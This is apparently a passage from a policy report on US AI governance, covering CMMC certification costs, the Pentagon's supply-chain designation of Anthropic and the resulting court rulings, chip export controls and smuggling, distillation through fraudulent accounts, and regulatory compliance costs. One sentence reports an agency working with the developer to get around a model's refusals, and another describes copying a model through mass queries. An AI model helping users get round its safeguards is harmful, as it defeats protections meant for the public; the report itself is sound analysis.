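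The main reason was the cost to small suppliers. In an account published by the Department of War, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs". The Small Business Administration estimated that outside certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). At that cost, a firm with $5 million in annual revenue would spend about 12% of a year's sales. Kelly Loeffler, who heads the Small Business Administration, said more than 100,000 small businesses were affected.

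It is unclear how much of that sum pays for certification. In a statement quoted by GovCon Wire, Loeffler called nearly the same amount "compliance costs", which could include the security measures themselves. When the Pentagon wrote the CMMC rules in 2024, it estimated that a Level 2 outside assessment would cost a small firm about $105,000 over three years. It left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because firms were already bound by contract to meet them. If the higher estimate includes those measures, contractors should have spent much of that money years ago, and some of the firms that could not afford certification had probably never met the standard they had attested to.

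The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments, and over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). This is weak evidence about the programme's merits, since most contractors would like to avoid an audit. But Matthew Travis, the head of CMMC's accreditation body, told the Pentagon that self-attestation had already been tried and had failed. Travis has an interest in outside assessments, but the inspector general, who has no such interest, had reached a similar view of unchecked promises. *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), by former Pentagon chief information officer Katie Arrington, also argues against loosening the standard.

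The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon had not properly assessed external factors that could hold CMMC back, and warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme. The suspension of Phase II works like a waiver for everyone. A Pentagon memo told officials to remove the outside-assessment terms from contracts and requests for bids that already had them (Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*).

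Some contractors are getting certified anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which most respondents either had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Redspin, which ran the survey, is an assessor, so its respondents may be unusually keen on certification. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two other industry surveys that found contractors more confident about their compliance but less able to prove it. One would expect that gap under self-assessment. In October the task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

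The cost objection hardly applies to frontier AI developers. Anthropic earns $593,800 in less than five minutes at its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate. The cost would matter much more to a ten-person company that builds a product on someone else's model, so an AI purchasing rule should probably distinguish between the two.

Davies's other complaint, that CMMC relies too much on assessments at a single point in time, is more relevant to AI. A three-year certificate would be a poor guide to the security of an AI company that changes its models and systems every few months. During the pause, the Pentagon is also still enforcing the second revision of the underlying standard, SP 800-171, although NIST published a third in 2024.

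### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Buyers can also use their power to remove a supplier's restrictions. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic made Claude Gov, a version for national security users with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

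In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording, so the eight agreements announced in May presumably contain it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

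On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws, and Pentagon offices got 180 days to remove its products.

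The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with lawful operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's behaviour during a conflict. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. He later said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission in real time before going beyond a restriction. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues more generally that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the maker of a mission-critical system should not keep control over lawful military uses.

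Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. It said it had never objected to any particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also had no technical means to see the Pentagon's prompts, or to change or shut down a model after the Pentagon deployed it, which the government eventually stopped disputing.

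### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Congress assigned cases under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system, and she held that Anthropic did not meet that definition.

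Lin also concluded that officials had punished the company for its public criticism. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close", and in April officials were discussing how agencies could use Anthropic's Mythos model. Both are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier.

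On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the reasoning. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person's motive does not matter. Anthropic had no off switch, but it shaped each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

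Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targeted deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or be labelled a security threat.

The majority's point about new versions is the Pentagon's best argument. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. However, this is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic's refusal set it apart. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, but that would not have removed Claude from the systems of contractors who already used it. The majority accepted that checking each contractor's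 use would have been slow and uncertain, and allowed what it called a "clean break".

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. Claude is therefore still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, but contractors may use it for unrelated work. The effect may be wider in practice, since Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* carried lawyers' advice that contractors should consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

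On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence.

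Whatever the courts finally decide, other AI companies have seen what can happen when a company refuses. A company that wants Pentagon work now has good reason to leave restrictions out of its terms, including those it thinks are needed because its model is unreliable. The dispute is also at odds with the voluntary NSA testing programme, which depends on companies trusting the government with their unreleased models.

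### How much revenue is at stake

The Pentagon agreement itself gave the government little leverage over Anthropic. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or an average of $100 million a year. That was about 1.8% of Anthropic's annualized revenue when the agreement began and about 0.15% a year later.

The supply-chain label was a far larger threat because it could drive away private customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation and the bans, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they all stayed in force. That means at least $2 billion, or about 3% of annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, which is roughly the maximum fine that the EU's AI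 Act sets for developers of general-purpose models. Anthropic gave this estimate while asking the court for relief, and Lin blocked the measures before her in late March. But in September Anthropic was still saying that the designation had cost it billions, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

A small defence contractor, by contrast, may earn nearly all its revenue from the Pentagon, so losing a single contract could close it. Purchasing conditions therefore put the most pressure on the suppliers least able to afford compliance, while the largest AI companies can give up an ordinary contract fairly easily.

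### Sellers, versions and changes of policy

A procurement condition applies only to companies that want to sell to the government. It does not bind a foreign developer that publishes an open model and never seeks an American contract, even though criminals can download that model. This limit matters less for the large American developers, most of which want government customers.

A condition may also cover only the version the government buys. Claude Gov and the commercial Claude had different usage policies and safeguards. The commercial safeguards could sometimes intervene when they detected harmful activity, while Claude Gov's monitoring only recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see. If the Pentagon had demanded better safeguards in Claude Gov, the commercial version, which criminals could use, would not have changed. Government buyers may want fewer safeguards than the public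 gets. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version in 2025, found that it refused some of the agency's prompts, and worked with Anthropic to get around the refusals.

An agency could avoid this by applying the requirement to the whole company instead of the product. For example, it could buy only from developers that protect every copy of a model's weights. A few contracts would then help protect everyone a thief might attack with a stolen model. But a developer that earns 0.15% of its revenue from the contract might give it up rather than pay for expensive security across its whole business.

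Purchasing policy is also easy to change. The June 2026 memorandum replaced President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, and the budget office's guidance of April 2025 replaced Biden-era rules on buying AI. CMMC's second phase was suspended without a change of president, eight months after the first phase began. Contractors that had paid early for certification lost part of their advantage over those that had waited. California's certification framework could be just as easy to change, because it rests on an executive order and a new governor takes office in January 2027.

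## Export controls on chips and models

Export controls require a licence to send specified goods, software or technology abroad. Because most leading AI models depend on chips designed by American companies, these controls can indirectly affect a Chinese developer that never sells to the US government and so is not bound by its purchasing conditions.

The Trump administration has rejected licensing for new AI models at home but requires licences for advanced chips going to China. The two positions are consistent if the aim is to stay ahead, because licensing models would slow American developers, while licensing chip exports slows their rivals and may leave more chips for American buyers. Chip makers and cloud companies bear most of the cost of export controls. But the controls can also harm domestic developers, as the directive on Anthropic's best models did in June 2026.

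### From classification to end-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. Its rules cover many chips made in Taiwan, because they extend to foreign products made with American technology. For an AI chip, the process has roughly five steps:

1. The exporter classifies the chip, mainly by its processing power. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the control list, and computers containing them under 4A090.
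2. The exporter checks the destination, the buyer, the buyer's parent company and the intended use. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese for this purpose.
3. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to the bureau, which consults other departments.
4. Officials judge the application under a stated policy. "Presumption of denial" means that they will almost always refuse, while "case-by-case review" gives the exporter a real chance.
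5. After delivery, officials may visit the site to confirm that the chips are there and that the buyer is using them as promised. In China they need the Chinese government's cooperation to do this.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China that show how detailed step 4 can be. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order, and that total shipments of the product to China won't exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The bureau expected about 100 extra applications a year.

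Wilful violations of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil fine is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, so it can grow with the deal, unlike California's fixed $1 million. A company that illegally exported $160 million of chips could owe $320 million.

### Measuring a chip's processing power

The main measure in the rules is total processing performance, or TPP:

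TPP = T × b

- T is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations.
- b is the bit length, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number in those operations.

Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses short numbers. If the product differs between formats, the highest one counts.

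Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which is 3.3 times the main threshold of 4,800. The weaker H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 296 trillion 8-bit or 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its TPP is 2,368 in either format.

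| Chip or threshold | TPP |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 |
| Lower threshold, 2023 | 2,400 |
| Main threshold, 2023 | 4,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,832 |
| Limit for case-by-case review, January 2026 | 21,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 |

The H20 falls just below the lower threshold by design. arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023) describes a restricted band between 2,400 and 4,800 TPP for chips with a performance density of 1.6 to 5.92. Density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a company could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each passed. A stricter density limit applies to chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, but the H20 also passes that test because its performance is low for its large area.

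Comparisons between chips can easily be off by a factor of two. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) credits the H200 with 3,958 trillion operations a second, 13 times the H20's 296. The H200 figure assumes that the chip can skip zeros in its data, but the H20 figure does not. Without that speedup, which the export rules do not count, the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20.

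TPP also doesn't account for memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Training a model usually depends on processing power, but running one often depends more on bandwidth. The H20 has a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second, about 25% more than Huawei's 910C, but only a fifth of the 910C's processing power. The H20 was therefore quite useful for serving chatbots, even though its TPP made it look harmless. The January 2026 rule added a bandwidth limit of 6.5 terabytes a second.

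### Closing gaps, from 2022 to 2024

The first broad controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips with both high processing power and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power of its best chips but had slower connections. Chinese companies could legally buy both new chips for about a year. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

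In October 2023 the US government stopped exempting chips with slow connections to other chips from its export controls, and adopted total processing performance (TPP) as its measure of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the older measure had relied on a count of "operations", a term the industry did not define consistently. Nvidia then released the H20 chip.

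A December 2024 rule added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more of the equipment for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to limit China's ability to make its own advanced chips, which a ban on selling finished chips could not do.

### The diffusion rule and model weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have had easy access, most other countries would have received limited quantities, and China and other adversaries would have received almost none. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as offering buyers American chips and models in exchange for accepting security conditions.

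The rule also created the first general export control on model weights, under the code 4E091. Hogan Lovells notes that it applied to closed models. Exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, although companies from close allies could use exceptions. Published weights were exempt, which made the control easier to enforce but left out the models that anyone could download.

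Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The formal repeal in November 2026 removed the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No company had to comply with the weight control, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked. It could have stopped an American company from openly moving weights to an insecure foreign data centre, but not thieves, who would have ignored the licence requirement.

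### The H20, the H200 and the government's share

According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the new administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. The arrangement was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the government did not promptly publish a regulation implementing it. China's regulators then discouraged or banned purchases of the H20, so US permission did not guarantee sales.

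In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)). This time the chips passed through the United States first, so the government could charge an import tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The government could therefore avoid calling the payment an export tax. Such a payment also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that it restricts for security reasons.

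The January 2026 rule put the H200 decision into effect. Its TPP limit of 21,000 is just above that of AMD's MI325X, about 20,900, so the bureau seems to have chosen the number to fit chips already on the market. More powerful chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, stayed under a presumption of denial.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, and the US government's 25% share would be $600 million. On November 17 the company said that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why or whether the halt was permanent (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that the company's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre revenue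 from China. The United States therefore still allowed applications to export H200s in late 2026, but Nvidia had no plans to use the permission.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may still be able to rent one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

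On May 31, 2026, the government issued guidance that chips sold to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence. A bureau spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that this had been the rule since 2023. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* attributes part of the confusion to the diffusion rule, which had moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations and which the government was not enforcing. The guidance did not stop a Singaporean company from buying chips and renting them to a Chinese one.

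The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, deals directly with rented computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems such as those of online shops. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion, but American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

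"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 758 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP per chip as the H100, totalled 32.4 million, so a foreign data centre would need a licence to rent out a cluster of that size. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would take about five months on 758 chips instead of two on 2,048. The threshold would seriously hinder training a much larger frontier model, but a developer willing to wait longer could still repeat a run like V3's below it. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres count together if their operator links them to share work. A developer might try to avoid the threshold by renting small blocks from unconnected providers, which would suit running a finished model better than training a new one.

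The bureau's press release said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that the Commerce Department had resisted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months. If that is right, part of the delay came from disagreement within the government.

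### How many chips smugglers have moved

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one of the company's systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was happening and that the supply chain had "sources of leakages" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026)). A system's weight does little to prevent diversion, since a buyer in Southeast Asia can order a whole shipment legally and send it on.

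The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It had to infer the total from scattered evidence, such as press reports and traders' claims, so the wide range is appropriate.

The research firm SemiAnalysis says its data shows that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026)). If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that would be roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. The firm's figure covers a longer period than the 2024 estimate, so the two don't necessarily conflict. It counts only known or inferred sites, and an error about a few large data centres could change the total considerably.

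Even half of SemiAnalysis's figure would be several times the number of chips Nvidia sold under license in the third quarter. Smuggling appears large enough to help China's leading developers, but nobody can say precisely how much.

### Prosecutions and enforcement staff

Criminal cases confirm that smugglers operate on a large scale, though they provide little evidence of the total amount smuggled. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. They alleged that a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, that many of these went on to China, and that the conspirators set out non-working replicas to fool inspectors.

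If the replica allegation is true, end-use checks have a weakness, because an inspector who counts boxes in a warehouse may miss the diversion. Switching on a random sample and reading the serial numbers would give the inspector a better chance of catching it, but this takes more time, and the bureau has few people abroad. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and a total budget of about $191 million a year. In the compliance condition, the penalty F is large but the chance of detection p may be very small.

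Companies can also exploit gaps in the list of restricted buyers. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended for a year a rule extending restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. Without that rule, a listed company may be able to buy through an unlisted affiliate.

Nvidia will require smaller cloud providers to verify the identity and location of people using its advanced chips, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). It announced the requirement the day before the congressional hearings of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, were due to begin. A chip seller is well placed to impose this condition because cloud providers depend on it for future chips. But it also has a financial reason to avoid strict checks, since they could lose it customers.

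### Bills to make chips report their location

The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location verification mechanism before they are exported. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

One method of checking a chip's location measures how long a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it can sign. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This could show whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China without revealing the exact building.

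Such a check would have made the alleged trick with replica servers much harder, because the replicas could not have signed a reply. Smugglers could still disconnect the real chips from the internet, but the exporter would notice the missing replies months before an inspector visited. Location checks would do nothing about remote use, since they would correctly place a chip that Megaspeed rented to a Chinese company in Southeast Asia.

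Nvidia has argued against building remote shutdown switches or hidden access into chips because hackers could exploit them. A location check does not require either, but buyers may not trust that a chip with one is free of the others. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20, so compulsory checks could drive some Chinese customers towards Huawei.

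### Copying a model through its answers

Chip controls also do little to stop distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs neither the stronger model's weights nor the computing power used to create it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

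Anthropic favours strict chip controls, so it has an interest in how the public views Chinese competitors, but it could also see the accounts and traffic behind its allegation. Even if true, the allegation would not mean that copying produced most of those companies' progress. Distillation is good at transferring a skill that another model already has, but the copier still needs chips to train and serve its own model. Controls on model weights would not have covered distillation. The practical defences are verifying customers' identities and detecting unusual patterns of questions.

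### Effects on Chinese computing power

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that supports tight controls, has published the most detailed estimate of the effect of export controls. Its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) forecast that China would produce 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. With no American exports and no smuggling, the United States would add 21 to 49 times as much capacity as China that year. Unlimited H200 sales would cut this advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how far American companies could use the faster 4-bit arithmetic of newer chips.

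These figures forecast the capacity each country would add in one year and exclude what it already owns. The high figure also assumes no smuggling, which SemiAnalysis's data contradicts. The real advantage in 2026 was probably well below 21 to 49 times, but IFP's comparison is still informative about direction. IFP estimated that a Chinese company using H200s could match an American training cluster at about 50% higher cost, which a subsidised company could afford.

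IFP also argued that exports to China reduce American supply when memory and factory capacity are scarce. It later calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the stronger B200s. Based on the TPP figures above, the delayed B200s would have 1.7 times the processing power of the exported H200s. The calculation assumes a fixed supply of the memory both chips use, so it would overstate the loss once producers expand that supply. The January 2026 rule tried to prevent such displacement by requiring exporters to certify that American orders would not suffer.

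The effect on Chinese models is harder to establish. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Leading open models were also about seven months behind in AISI's hacking tests. Without controls, the gap might have been two months or the same seven. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement is unusually direct evidence that the controls hurt, and he had little reason to overstate the effect of American policy, but it concerns only one company.

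Chinese chip makers have improved but remain behind. According to IFP, the H200 has 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. IFP did not expect Huawei to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. It also cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's main advanced chip manufacturer, would increase production for Huawei's AI chips 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026.

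Two kinds of American export control have opposite effects on Chinese chip production. A ban on selling finished chips to China gives Chinese buyers a reason to order from Huawei, while restrictions on memory and manufacturing equipment make it harder for Huawei to fill those orders. Chinese output can therefore rise while the controls still work, and it can stay low even if the ban has led some buyers to switch to Huawei.

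### Buying time or building competitors

Supporters say the controls gain time because developers need chips to train models, run experiments and operate large numbers of agents. A country with fewer chips should therefore progress more slowly and deploy less. IFP adds that computing power will become more valuable as AI does more of the research. The extra months improve security only if governments and companies use them to fix vulnerable software and protect model weights, since a seven-month lead achieves little if a thief can copy the best model.

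Opponents reply that the United States is giving up a large market and creating its own competitors. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country". *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) argues that the restrictions may bring Huawei and Cambricon customers that subsidies never could. Customers who cannot rely on Nvidia must adapt their software to Chinese chips, and they may not switch back. If companies elsewhere did the same, the common tools of AI development would no longer be American.

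As early as 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged to commenters that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gaps that American companies left, but said it had aimed the controls at essential items that China did not make itself. Other commenters had said that American firms often reinvest Chinese revenue in research, so lost sales could eventually weaken the American lead.

The controls have real costs, but critics sometimes blame Washington for too much of them. Beijing restricted the H20 itself, and it has promoted domestic chips under both loose and strict American rules. Nvidia also stopped H200 shipments while the January rule still allowed it to apply for licences. The November rule has a clearer commercial effect. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, though some of it may go ahead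 with other customers.

For now, the argument for buying time is stronger over the next year or two, because Chinese factories cannot make enough chips to replace the American ones. The argument about competitors looks further ahead and could still prove right. Several kinds of evidence would help separate them:

- **Chinese sales while the H200 was available.** If American chips displace Chinese ones, orders for Huawei and Cambricon should have weakened during 2026 and recovered after Nvidia stopped shipping. If Chinese makers sold everything they could produce throughout, as IFP predicted, H200 sales simply added to China's total.
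- **The price of smuggled chips.** A chip that costs twice as much in Shenzhen as in Singapore is scarce in China, so the controls are working. A small difference would suggest that smugglers can meet most of the demand.
- **Customers in other countries.** The warning about American standards implies that data centres in places such as Malaysia and Brazil will start choosing Huawei even when they can get Nvidia chips. Chinese sales inside China are much weaker evidence, because buyers there have little choice.
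- **Where Chinese companies train their models.** SemiAnalysis expects the November rule to push training back to China while companies keep running models abroad. Foreign data centres have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or cut off large Chinese customers. If Chinese models then fall further behind, rented chips were probably important. If the gap stays at about seven months, Chinese developers may have found enough chips at home, learned to manage with fewer, or copied more from American models.

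## How much delay the rules cause

Governments use export controls partly to slow foreign developers down. Rules on testing, reporting and security can slow domestic developers too, even though nobody intends it. Companies and politicians use the word "delay" for several different costs:

- staff time and paperwork
- waiting before a release
- releases that a company withholds from a market altogether
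- slower research on the next model.

Researchers have counted late and withheld releases in Europe, and a few public cases show how long American companies have waited. Nearly all the figures for paperwork are forecasts, and nobody has measured the effect on research.

### Paperwork at frontier developers

The most detailed estimate for large developers is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It calculated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft of the AI Act, the toughest version then under negotiation, and counted only work beyond what companies already did.

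| Cost per model | Trained with 10^24 operations | Trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €363,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluations | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €1.41 million |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The internal evaluations are assumed to need five extra full-time staff, paid San Francisco salaries, for three months with the smaller model and just over five months with the larger one.

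The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and some choices in its estimate make the burden look light. It left out the cost of protecting model weights, which could be large. It also divided the compliance cost by the full price of the chips, although a company can reuse them for later models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. If training costs $300 million, the compliance cost for the larger model would be about half a percent of that, which is still small.

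American forecasts support the same conclusion. When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports under President Biden's AI order, it expected them to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that trade associations called this far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and they estimated between 280 and 1,140 hours for the first year. Chatbots' estimates are poor evidence of what real companies spend, but even the highest is less than one full-time employee works in a year.

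Official estimates of this kind have a bad record, and they err in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditor, which found one estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

### Costs for small firms

Fixed compliance costs burden small firms much more than large ones. Whittaker's *EU AI Act* describes a survey of more than 100 European AI start-ups. About half expected to spend €160,000–330,000 complying with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and 19% expected to spend more. A later survey by The App Association, a trade group, found a median revenue of $2.15 million. For a firm of that size, €160,000–330,000 is 9–18% of a year's sales. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system.

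These forecasts concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they are of little use for estimating the delay from rules for frontier models. An amending law has also postponed the EU's high-risk duties until at least December 2027. The App Association's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) welcomes other relief in that law, including priority access for smaller firms to an EU sandbox, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

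Small firms can also lose money when a large developer releases a model late. The App Association estimates that delayed models and product launches cost each small technology firm in the EU and UK an average of €94,000–322,000 a year, but an arithmetic error makes that range much too high.

The association estimates that a 12-month delay causes firms to miss $313,000 in savings per firm, but its calculation leaves out the size of the saving. It multiplies median operating costs of $1.75 million a year by the share of firms that save money with AI (85%), the share that face delays (60%), the share of savings that depend on the delayed models (50%) and the share of savings that firms cannot recover in other ways (70%). This treats AI as if it could eliminate all of a firm's costs, whereas the association's own survey puts the saving at 8.9% of costs. Including that figure reduces the estimate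 to about $28,000 for a 12-month delay, and from $78,000 to about $7,000 for a three-month one.

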